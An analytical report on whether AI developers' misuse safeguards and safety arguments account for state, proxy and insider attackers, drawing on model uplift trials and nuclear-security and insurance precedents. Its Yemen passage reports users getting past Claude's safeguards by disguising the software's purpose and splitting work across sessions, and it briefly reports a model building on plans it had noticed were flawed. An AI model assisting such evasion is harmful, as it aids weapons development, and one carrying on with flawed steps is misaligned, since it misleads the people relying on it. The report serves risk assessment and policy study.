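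A developer can use this point only if its safeguards hold against states, and a developer that excludes states makes no such claim. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, in June 2026, it said that a determined and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of reaching the model's biology abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority. If a state does steal the weights, its gain comes from the developer having trained the model, so withholding the public version would not prevent it.

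### What held back the Soviet and Iraqi programs

Written knowledge was seldom the scarcest resource in the programs that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied, as the years of trouble at the Soviet plant in Stepnogorsk showed. Secrecy rules also limited how much teams at different Soviet institutes could learn from each other's failures.

Iraq had more basic difficulties. It began a program in the mid-1970s, closed it within a few years after making little progress, and started again in 1985 with a largely new team. By the 1991 Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but specialists who later studied the weapons doubted they would have spread the agents well.

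| What was scarce | Where a model could help | Where it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill | Explaining why an experiment failed, teaching new staff | Giving staff practice at the bench |
| Organization | Planning, paperwork, dealing with suppliers | Managers who interfere or punish bad news |
| Continuity | Keeping usable records after people leave | Replacing a team that has worked together for years |
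| Advice from other specialists | Standing in for a consultant | Proving that a design works |

A program like Iraq's would have more to gain than one like the Soviet Union's. The Iraqi team had to build much of its expertise as it went along, while Soviet scientists could consult experienced colleagues, at least within their own institute. The earlier threshold for moderately resourced state programs in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reflected this difference. It counted the design of new weapons, much faster work and a dramatic drop in technical barriers as substantial help.

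A model could make some management problems worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to build on whatever plan the user gave it, sometimes carrying out steps it had already noticed were flawed. It also tended to give timelines that experts had to make it retract. In a program whose scientists are afraid to report failure, an assistant like this would add to the false optimism.

Cyber operations have fewer physical bottlenecks. They need skilled operators and many hours of work at a computer, and a model can supply much of both. The third premise is therefore much weaker for hacking than for biology.

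### What experts gain

Most uplift trials recruit novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomized trial of novices in dual-use laboratory biology, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot with people who had never worked in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the trial in which models made novices about four times as accurate, also compared novices with experts. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only the internet, so the trial didn't measure how much a model would have helped them.

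Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 came closer. The two attack-planning exercises used an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, while the crop exercise used the final model.

| Exercise | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a catastrophic biological attack | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Moderate to high uplift on most steps by the teams' own account; every plan had critical gaps |
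| Planning an attack with a new chemical agent | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift overall; the group with the model did significantly better |
| Protecting crops from an engineered fungus | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, for 16 hours | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

The crop exercise gave the strongest sign that a model could replace rare expertise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average, and the pairs finished in two. Generalist pairs took the top two of six places, but this is weak evidence because it would happen by chance one time in five if generalists and specialists were equally good (3/6 × 2/5). With so few pairs, specialists could also have a real advantage and still lose.

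Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September with two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. Biology experts who tested the model on weapons scenarios gave it a median score of 2 on a 0-to-4 scale, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Of three chemists, two rated it close to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for advice at the level of a world-leading expert.

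Tests of two Mythos models count against the premise that experts learn little from them. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, people with more expertise got more out of the model. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. State programs have staff who can do this checking.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still judged the model to be below its threshold, which requires a model to replace scarce experts. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and, in its *System Card* (2026), about Claude Opus 5.5. A model can therefore be below the threshold and still give a state meaningful help.

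None of the participants resembled a state program. They worked alone or in groups of two or three, had no classified data, and produced plans that nobody tested in a laboratory. The trials measured the models against the internet or estimates of unaided work, but a state's real alternative is an open-weight model, so the trials could overstate what one more commercial model adds.

### Saved time, staff and secrecy

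Faster planning shortens a project only as much as planning was slowing it down. If planning takes up a fraction f of a project that lasts T months, and a model makes that part k times faster, the project takes

T × (1 − f + f/k)

Suppose planning takes one year of a five-year project. A model that makes planning 36 times faster, as the graders' average implies, saves almost the whole year. An open-weight model that makes it only ten times faster saves nearly 11 months, so the frontier model adds less than one month. The substitution argument works well with these figures, though those for the project and the weaker model are invented but plausible.

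It works less well when the frontier model can do something the free model can't, as with the browser attacks, or when it raises the chance that the project succeeds at all. If better advice lets a program succeed when it would otherwise have failed, the program gains far more than a month.

Saving staff matters even to a rich state, because trained and trusted people are hard to find. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic exposed in September used AI to register lookalike websites, send deceptive emails and watch for victims who fell for them. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Russian intelligence had capable hackers long before this, so the group's gain was in speed and scale. Anthropic didn't measure how much of that gain another model could have provided.

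A model can also help a program stay secret, because a scientist can ask it for advice instead of bringing in a consultant who might talk. A commercial model is a poor choice for this, because its developer may read the questions. A program that cares most about secrecy would prefer a model on its own machines, even a weaker one.

### Why state-linked users go to the trouble

State-linked scientists and hackers have used false locations, resellers and new identities to reach American models, so they presumably expected to gain something they couldn't get as easily elsewhere. The expected gain need not have been large, since a reseller's subscription costs a government institute very little. They may have chosen these models out of habit, because a colleague recommended them, or because they were better for programming.

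The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic described probably had a free alternative that was about as good. The classifiers kept this person on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for weeks. Haiku 4.5 scores about 143 on Epoch AI's general index, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a free Chinese model from December 2025, scores about 146. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology specifically, but convenience seems the more likely reason for staying. The reseller platform sent biology requests to more permissive models, which also suggests that its users could manage without Claude when it refused.

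The US government has acted as if foreign access matters. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable, and the company responded by taking the model offline worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction. It was concerned about how well the safeguards worked, and that concern could apply to foreign criminals as much as to governments, so the episode is weak evidence of how much a state would gain.

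### When "no meaningful uplift" is credible

The claim that a frontier model adds little to a state program is most believable when the model is no better at the task than the best open-weight model, since the state could use that one instead. It is also believable when the program lacks something physical that the model can't help it get, such as nuclear material. It is hard to defend for a new frontier model in cyber operations, or for a biological program that has money but few specialists.

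Restricting access helps if the restriction holds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a version with strong biology and cyber safeguards that anyone can use, and another version that organizations must apply for. A developer could test separately how much each version helps an expert team.

A suitable trial would give experienced teams a harmless, months-long project that includes laboratory work. Some teams would use the new model, and others would use the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. A third group without AI would show how much of the gain comes from having any model. Government scientists could take part, bringing tools and knowledge that the public lacks. The organizers would record whether each team succeeded, along with its time, staff and errors.

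Even a good trial could rule out only fairly large gains. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of teams needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is how much finishing times vary between teams and δ is the difference the trial should detect. If σ is half the average finishing time, detecting a 50 percent saving takes 16 teams per group, which a government could probably afford. Detecting a 10 percent saving takes about 390. A developer that wanted to claim "no meaningful uplift" would have to say beforehand how large a gain counts as meaningful, and justify that figure by the harm the program could already do without the model.

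## Can the line between covered and excluded attackers be held?

The line between covered and excluded attackers is clear enough to help a developer design safeguards, but not clear enough to separate the risks the two groups pose. States arm outside groups, hire contractors and train scientists who may later act alone. AI has also made it harder to tell a state from a capable individual, since both can now run similar operations.

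### A missile cell in Yemen

A state can cross the line between excluded and covered attackers by sponsoring a group. The missile-building cell in northern Yemen that Anthropic calls GTG-87001 may be an example. It was developing a guided rocket with a flight computer about as powerful as a phone, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glider.

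Its members used Claude Code in place of software engineers. They ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write guidance code, one to do research and one to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the members got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help find out what went wrong. Anthropic banned their accounts, but they had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

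Anthropic did not name the group. The Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) places the users in territory held by the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) describes Houthi involvement as likely, and so do Volz and CNN.

Even if they are right, the cell is hard to classify. The Houthis hold Yemen's capital and have their own army, but hardly any government recognizes them as the country's rulers. United Nations investigators have also linked their missiles to Iran, which denies arming them. The cell could count as a non-state group, a proxy or the weapons program of an unrecognized government. Anthropic's 2025 security standard covered terrorists but excluded a few non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, and the Houthis could arguably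 belong in either class.

Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons development cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Nobody has shown where this cell's hardware came from. But any sponsor who supplied rocket parts would have made Claude's help more valuable, because guidance code has little use without a rocket.

### Contractors and freelancers

States also pay people outside government to do this kind of work. In May 2026 a team in Russia, which Anthropic calls GTG-27005, started using Claude to build software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It trained the image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

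The team claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defense and two state technology programs, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic judged that the team was probably a group of freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state entity. Of the nine accounts it linked to the team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Whether the team was a proxy or an independent group therefore depends on payments Anthropic can't see.

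The surveillance system in Mali shows that a contractor can have state backing and still look like a skilled individual by headcount and spending. Anthropic believes that its builder was an independent consultant in Bamako, working with state intelligence and using a single Claude subscription. The system drew on all three of the country's national mobile networks and could produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Somebody working alone would be very unlikely to get that kind of access.

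The best-documented hacking contractor is i-Soon, a private company in Shanghai. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal files online, including contracts, sales material and staff chats. The files showed that i-Soon broke into foreign governments' networks for Chinese police, intelligence and military customers. A year later the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors alleged that the company billed $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into and dealt with at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus.

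According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes hacked on government orders and sometimes on its own initiative, looking for a buyer afterward. When it acted on its own, it was a criminal business that became a state supplier only after the sale. A developer that caught such a company during the break-in couldn't classify it by its customer, because it wouldn't have one yet. The Chinese-speaking team in Changsha that included two undergraduates may have been in a similar position.

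### The anthrax letters

An insider acting alone falls on the covered side of the line but can have a state's materials and training. If the FBI was right, the anthrax letters of 2001 were such a case. The letters, mailed to American news organizations and two senators, praised Allah and called for death to America and Israel, as if Islamist terrorists had written them. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army, had sent them and had acted alone.

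A misuse safety argument that covers "individuals" would include Ivins, but tests with science graduates would reveal nothing about what he could do.

The FBI took almost seven years to reach this conclusion. It first investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI then compared mutations in the mailed spores with more than 1,000 laboratory samples, and traced the spores to a flask Ivins was responsible for. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

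In 2011 a panel of the National Academies found that the spores in the letters were consistent with having come from that flask. But it found the genetic evidence weaker than the government had claimed, partly because the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture. The panel reviewed only the science, so it did not judge whether Ivins was guilty.

Even with physical evidence and the power to search homes and laboratories, the FBI left room for doubt. A developer usually has only account records and conversations, and may have to decide within hours.

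### Why sophistication no longer identifies a state

Anthropic warns that the sophistication of a cyberattack no longer shows who is behind it, based on a comparison of its September 2026 cases. The activist, several criminals and the Russian spies each kept up a campaign that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

The method Anthropic documented in the Chinese campaign of 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Free software such as PentAGI, a framework for running hacking agents, makes much of that method available to anyone. Google's researchers have reached a similar view, with SecurityWeek reporting that AI lets attackers work on a scale more typical of larger groups, such as those affiliated with states.

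This finding is based on cases that the companies selected as notable, and it covers only labor and tools. An individual with a model still lacks a government's intercepted communications, human agents and legal protection. The gap between individuals and governments is probably wider in biology, where an attacker needs materials and a laboratory.

Investigators can also consider an attacker's targets. Anthropic linked the Russian espionage group to a state partly because it chose Ukrainian military targets. But targets become visible only once an operation is under way, and a patriotic freelancer might choose the same ones.

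If small teams can do the work of large ones, a boundary based on resources moves as models improve. The smallest state operation on RAND's scale has 100 people for a year. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work in the Chinese campaign. If a model took over the same share of the state operation, the number of people needed would fall to between

100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10 and 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20

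Ten is about the size of RAND's funded group. The calculation overstates how much the model helps, since it leaves out the time people spend checking its output and any work that isn't hands-on. Even so, a much smaller saving would bring some funded groups within reach of what only states could do before.

How new models affect a safety argument depends on where the developer drew the line. If the argument covers everyone with less than $30,000, the same people stay covered but become more dangerous with each new model, so old estimates of their abilities go out of date. If it excludes everyone above a certain level of skill, new models raise some attackers above that level, and the argument covers fewer people even though its wording hasn't changed.

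Anthropic's 2025 security standard combined both kinds of test. It excluded about ten non-state groups, which had to have a state's resources or backing and be able to build new attacks from unknown software flaws. By May 2026, according to Google, criminals had used AI to develop such an attack. Criminals without a state's resources or backing are still covered attackers under the standard, so a company that applied it would have to stop people who can do some of what the excluded groups do.

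### A dispute over excluded insiders

A line can also be unclear because people read its wording differently. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, claimed in a post there, *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

Anthropic's policy listed corporate espionage teams among the covered attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude's weights in their data centers, and an executive at any of them could give such a team physical access to the machines. Habryka argued that a competent team could then extract the weights. He estimated only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He still objected, because Anthropic had promised protection against the whole class of attackers, however motivated they were.

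Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. He also pointed to the May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, including staff at Anthropic's competitors. He and others he had asked expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

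Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic disputed the larger figure. He had understood sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he didn't think that thousands of people at partner companies had that access. He could not explain why the policy referred to *systems* instead. He thought the scenario added little risk, because his main concern at that level of capability was individuals and small terrorist groups, and he considered keeping out most opportunistic attackers enough for that threat. He said he would push for clearer wording.

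Karnofsky's narrower reading excludes fewer attackers, so Anthropic's security would have to withstand more of them, including data center staff without authorized access. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he wasn't confident. Another participant noted that Amazon designs its hardware so that no employee can reach customers' data, and that an outside review had found no gaps. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating such protections, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

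Another objection in the same discussion applies under either reading. Criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account. The criminals are covered attackers, but the employee may be an excluded insider. Anthropic's promise about criminals would then depend on how well Anthropic can limit what insiders do, and it makes no promise about sophisticated insiders.

### How excluded states change covered risk

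Covered risk also depends on excluded attackers when a state gives a covered group materials, tools or money. Suppose that an attack needs both know-how and materials, and that a group's chance of success is

P = k × m

where k is the chance that it has the know-how and m is the chance that it gets the materials. A model raises k from 10 to 50 percent. For a group without a sponsor, m is 10 percent, so the model raises P from 1 to 5 percent. A group with a sponsor has an m of 80 percent, and the model raises its P from 8 to 40 percent. The same help adds 4 percentage points for the first group and 32 for the second.

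If one group in 20 has a sponsor, the average gain is

0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 32 = 5.4 percentage points

A developer that tested only people without sponsors would report an average gain of 4 points, which is about a quarter too low. Sponsored groups would account for 30 percent of the added risk. If a war led states to sponsor one group in five, the average gain would rise to 9.6 points, even if the model, the safeguards and the number of groups stayed the same.

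These figures are invented, and the sponsored share could be much smaller for weapons of mass destruction. States seem very reluctant to give chemical or biological weapons to outside groups, partly because they would lose control of the weapons, but they share missiles and hacking tools more readily.

The developer could exclude sponsored groups as well. Its estimate for the remaining groups would then be correct, but its argument would no longer cover part of the risk. The developer would also need a way to recognize sponsored groups.

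### When a developer cannot sort its users

A developer chooses the participants in a red-team exercise and knows how skilled they are, but it doesn't know how skilled its real users are. To cite usage records as evidence that covered attackers rarely get past the safeguards, it has to know which of the recorded attackers were covered.

Resellers and stolen credentials make this line hard to hold because they hide who is behind an account. In one case that CNN describes, a user with suspected links to China's military thought they were using Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for surveillance work, but someone had rerouted the requests to Claude. Neither the user nor Anthropic could have known at first whom they were dealing with.

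Detected cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic points out that attackers who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, while skilled ones make their requests look beneficial. A developer that judges its safeguards by the attackers it catches may therefore learn mostly how well they work against unskilled ones.

Because state users are rare, even a fairly accurate method of identifying them can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspicious accounts belong to states. A method that recognizes 80 percent of them, and wrongly labels 5 percent of the others as states, would flag 16 state accounts and 49 others. About three-quarters of the accounts labeled "state" would belong to somebody else. The other four state accounts would remain among the 935 that the developer treats as covered, and they could matter a lot in an estimate of harm even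 though they are so few.

### What a fuzzy line is still good for

The line can be useful even if it isn't sharp. Any sensible definition would put an untrained teenager and Russia's foreign intelligence service on opposite sides. A classifier can also block a request without identifying who sent it. The developer needs the line mainly to decide how strong an attacker to test against, and it can leave a margin for error by hiring a red team much more skilled than that attacker.

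This defense of fuzzy lines works well for safeguard design. It is less convincing for conclusions about total risk, because attackers near the line may be unusually dangerous. A proxy or an insider can have some of a state's means without all of its reasons for restraint. A developer could count such attackers twice, once as covered attackers in its tests and once in its estimate of the risk it leaves out. This would make the estimated total too high, which is safer than making it too low.

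### Defining attackers by identity or by capability

The cases above look different depending on whether a developer considers who the attackers are, what resources they visibly have, or what they can do.

| Case | Identity | Visible resources | Demonstrated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen cell | Probably Houthi, so a rebel group or an unrecognized government | A small team | Building and test-firing a guided rocket |
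| Russian drone team | Freelancers with unverified state funding | A small team | Running drone software on real circuit boards |
| Mali consultant | Independent, but working with state intelligence | One subscription | Building a surveillance system for a whole country |
| i-Soon | Private company with state customers | A commercial hacking business | Breaking into foreign governments' networks |
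| Anthrax mailer, if the FBI was right | Government scientist acting alone | One person | Producing and mailing lethal spores |

A definition based on identity is hard to enforce. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 also covered foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic cut off every user to make sure it complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, apparently because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Such a rule would also bar a British vaccine researcher but admit an American with Ivins's job.

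Anthropic moved toward a definition based on capability in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, its threshold for novel weapons previously covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the revision introduced the current test of whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Testers can check for this ability without knowing who will use the model, and help counts the same whether the user is a ministry, a contractor or a sect.

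But a capability test isn't enough to estimate risk, because it provides little information about how many attacks people will attempt. That number depends on motives and fear of retaliation, which differ greatly between a government and an apocalyptic sect. A developer therefore has good reason to set its safeguards based on attackers' capability but estimate the number of attempts based on who the attackers are, with a range wide enough to account for attackers it can't classify.

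## How have other fields treated attackers their safeguards were not designed to stop?

Nuclear regulators and insurers excluded some attackers long before AI developers did. American nuclear plants must withstand a specified attack, but by law the government is responsible for defending them against enemy states. Many cyber insurers refuse to pay for the worst damage that states cause. Both exclusions have led to lawsuits, because somebody still had to weigh the remaining risk or pay for the damage.

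### The attack a nuclear plant must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses a "design basis threat" to describe the attackers a plant must be able to stop. Its rules have included one since 1979, and the NRC revises it as threats change.

The current version, in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die. They may come in several groups, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, and an employee may help them from inside. Plants must also guard against truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The public text defines the attackers by what they can do, without naming a country or cause.

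The list doesn't include attacks from the air. The NRC considers stopping them mainly a job for aviation security, but plants still have to prepare for them. A 2009 rule requires plants to have ways to limit fire damage and procedures for responding to aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). Staff also report flights over their plants. In March 2026, drones flew over the Byron plant in Illinois for more than two hours, and an NRC log shows that the plant contacted the FBI, the Federal Aviation Administration and the county sheriff.

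Rules that cover the same attackers can require different levels of protection. Nuclear plants must currently prevent these attackers from seriously damaging the reactor core or sabotaging spent fuel. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, would let plants instead aim to keep any release of radiation below a set dose. A plant could skip most of the main security rule if it showed that no attack within the design basis threat would cause a release above that dose, even without guards or operators stepping in.

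The NRC (2026) says the change would focus on credible risks without compromising security. Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), objects that the change would tolerate attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. An AI developer could similarly keep the same list of covered attackers but accept more harm from them.

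### Enemies of the United States

The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* doesn't require a company applying for a reactor license to add protection specifically against attacks by an enemy of the country. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) extends this exclusion to other kinds of license and defines an enemy as "a foreign government or other person". A terrorist group could therefore fall under both the exclusion and the design basis threat. In practice, the NRC expects a plant to resist attacks that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, and leaves stronger attacks to the government.

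The exclusion dates from a dispute over two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, feared a bombing attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, let him join the licensing case but refused to hear evidence about enemy attacks. In 1967 it wrote this practice into its rules.

Siegel challenged the license and the rule, and lost both cases in the D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The Commission had argued that civilian companies can't predict an enemy's weapons or design a plant to survive them, that Americans look to the military for this protection, and that much of the relevant information is secret. The court agreed and said that Congress expected applicants to prove their plants secure against their "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", not against what a foreign enemy might do decades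 later. It reasoned that requiring more would have stifled civilian nuclear power.

*Siegel* supports excluding states from what a company must defend against. It doesn't support Anthropic's 2025 claim that its model would not meaningfully help states, because the Commission didn't argue that an attack would do little damage.

The Commission also noted that heavy containment and shutdown systems, which it required for other reasons, could help protect a reactor in an enemy attack. Similarly, AI safeguards built to stop novices can slow down a state.

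Siegel argued that the Commission should consider the danger over the reactors' whole expected life, from 1970 to 2011, and not just the world situation in 1967. An AI developer has less excuse for keeping an old exclusion, because it releases new models every few months and can reconsider at each release who might misuse them.

### Must the licensing decision still weigh those attacks?

*Siegel* settled what a plant's owner must build, but not whether the government has to consider an attack before it grants a license. That question came up under a later law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but it doesn't require a particular decision.

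In December 2001 the utility PG&E applied to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the environmental review to cover terrorism. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused, and the group, the Sierra Club and a local resident took the NRC to court. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for refusing in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006).

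| The NRC's reason | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too remote from the decision to grant a license | The NRC was reviewing its security "top to bottom" against the same threat, and it had not answered the claim that the storage site would attract attackers |
| Nobody can calculate the probability | The NRC can study likely methods, weak points and releases of radiation without a precise number |
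| NEPA doesn't require a worst-case analysis | The challengers had asked for the range of likely effects, not the most extreme one |
| A public review would expose secrets | The NRC can keep part of the review secret and still accept information from the public |

The judges rejected the challengers' claims under the Atomic Energy Act, which governs reactor safety, and did not order PG&E to build stronger defenses. The NRC had to consider the possibility of an attack, but it could still approve the storage site.

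This duty turned out to be modest. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, which Mothers for Peace challenged and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011). The court also refused to order a closed hearing where the group could see sensitive security information. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the same court held that the Navy had to consider terrorism before redeveloping a site in San Diego, and found that the Navy had done so adequately.

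The Third Circuit came to the opposite conclusion in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's license for 20 years. The judges sided with the NRC for two reasons, and said that either was enough.

One reason was causation. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, an agency must study an effect only if its decision has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to that effect. The Third Circuit thought this requirement roughly matched the limits of an agency's control. The NRC controls equipment inside a plant but not the airspace above it. An attack would also require a criminal to act and every agency responsible for stopping that criminal to fail. The judges worried that the NRC would spend scarce time on risks it could do little about.

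The other reason was that the NRC had already concluded, in a general review of license renewals, that the risk from sabotage was small and that the damage would be no worse than from a severe accident. New Jersey had offered no evidence to the contrary.

The two cases differed in that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility and Oyster Creek an existing one. But the Third Circuit also openly rejected the Ninth Circuit's legal test. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) described the result as a split between the courts.

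The Ninth Circuit's approach is more useful for judging total risk, because the limits of an agency's control don't show how dangerous the excluded attacks are. The NRC's finding about damage is also incomplete without the probability of an attack. If a severe accident and a successful attack each had a one in 100,000 chance per year and would do the same damage, including the attack would double the expected harm. Relying on such a comparison would be even harder for an AI developer, because an attack by a state could do much more damage than one by a novice.

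Agencies now have more legal freedom to leave such risks out. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer to agencies on how broad an environmental review should be. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court* (2025) suggests that the ruling could let the NRC narrow its reviews significantly. ACOEL (2025), an association of environmental lawyers, notes that the Ninth Circuit has since applied this deference to environmental assessments, the type of document at issue in the Diablo Canyon case. An agency that ignored terrorism today would have a better chance of winning in the Ninth Circuit than the NRC had in 2006.

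The NRC has also proposed limiting its reviews to effects within its authority (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul*). State attorneys general object in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) that the new definition would cover only effects with a reasonable connection to radiological safety or national defense. An attack that released radiation would seem to have that connection, so the definition might not exclude terrorism. The final rule is planned for December 18, 2026 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

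### Merck and the war exclusion

Excluding an attacker can also determine who pays after an attack. Standard property insurance has long excluded war, partly because a war can damage so many properties at once that insurers couldn't pay every claim. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, widely blamed on Russia, tested whether this exclusion applied to damage caused by a computer program.

The drug maker Merck said NotPetya had infected about 40,000 of its computers and cost it $1.4 billion. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance against "all risks". Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

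To use this exclusion, the insurers had to show both that a government was responsible and that the attack was hostile or warlike. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, reasoning that the wording suggested traditional warfare and that the insurers had never updated it, although they knew that states carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion didn't cover an attack that reached a civilian company through accounting software, whoever was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was to hear the case.

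The courts could therefore decide who should pay without deciding whether Russia was responsible. They also applied the common rule that an unclear exclusion in an insurance contract counts against the insurer that wrote it. Readers of an AI safety argument have no such protection. If the argument doesn't make clear which attackers it excludes, the developer can give its own interpretation later, as happened in the dispute over Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders".

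### Lloyd's writes a new exclusion

Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, tried to clarify which cyberattacks insurance covers. In August 2022 it told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023. It was concerned that a single attack could spread so widely that the market couldn't absorb the losses.

Lloyd's required cyber insurance policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. An insurer could still cover a company for the theft of its files by a foreign intelligence service, provided the attack didn't have such wide effects. The exclusion therefore depended on the scale of the damage as well as the identity of the attacker.

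The attacker's identity still mattered, so Lloyd's required each policy to explain how the insurer and customer would attribute an attack to a state. One set of model clauses relied mainly on attribution by the government of the country where the affected computers were located. Until that government reached a conclusion, the insurer could make its own reasonable inference.

After the NotPetya attack, Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, while the American and British governments took almost eight months. Under such a clause, a company with computers in several countries might have got different answers at different times. A government could also delay blaming anyone for diplomatic reasons, leaving a customer waiting for payment. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents Lloyd's insurers, later published versions of the clauses without the attribution wording, but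 insurers and customers would then have to settle who was responsible some other way.

Insurers may exclude a loss because it could be enormous, so an exclusion can be a sign of a large risk. The customer then pays for the damage, which the exclusion does nothing to reduce.

### Where the comparisons fail

A reactor is a target in a known place, so a government can patrol the airspace around it and send police or soldiers to defend it. An AI model is a tool that an attacker can use against targets anywhere. Governments can investigate state hackers or restrict access to a model, but they have no arrangement for commercial models like the one that protects a power plant. A government has no reason to attack a plant it defends, but it may want to use a powerful model in its own operations.

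A case that the Third Circuit mentioned in *New Jersey* resembles AI misuse more closely. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued the manufacturers of the fertilizer used in the bomb. The Third Circuit ruled that the bombing was not a natural or probable result of any defect in the fertilizer, and that the terrorists' actions broke the chain of causation. A developer whose model was misused by a state could make a similar argument.

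But a developer that runs a model on its own servers has much more control over misuse than a fertilizer maker, which can't monitor a bag after selling it, because the developer can screen each request and ban the user. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning about control, that is a reason to hold the developer responsible for more. This argument is weaker once a state has stolen or downloaded the weights.

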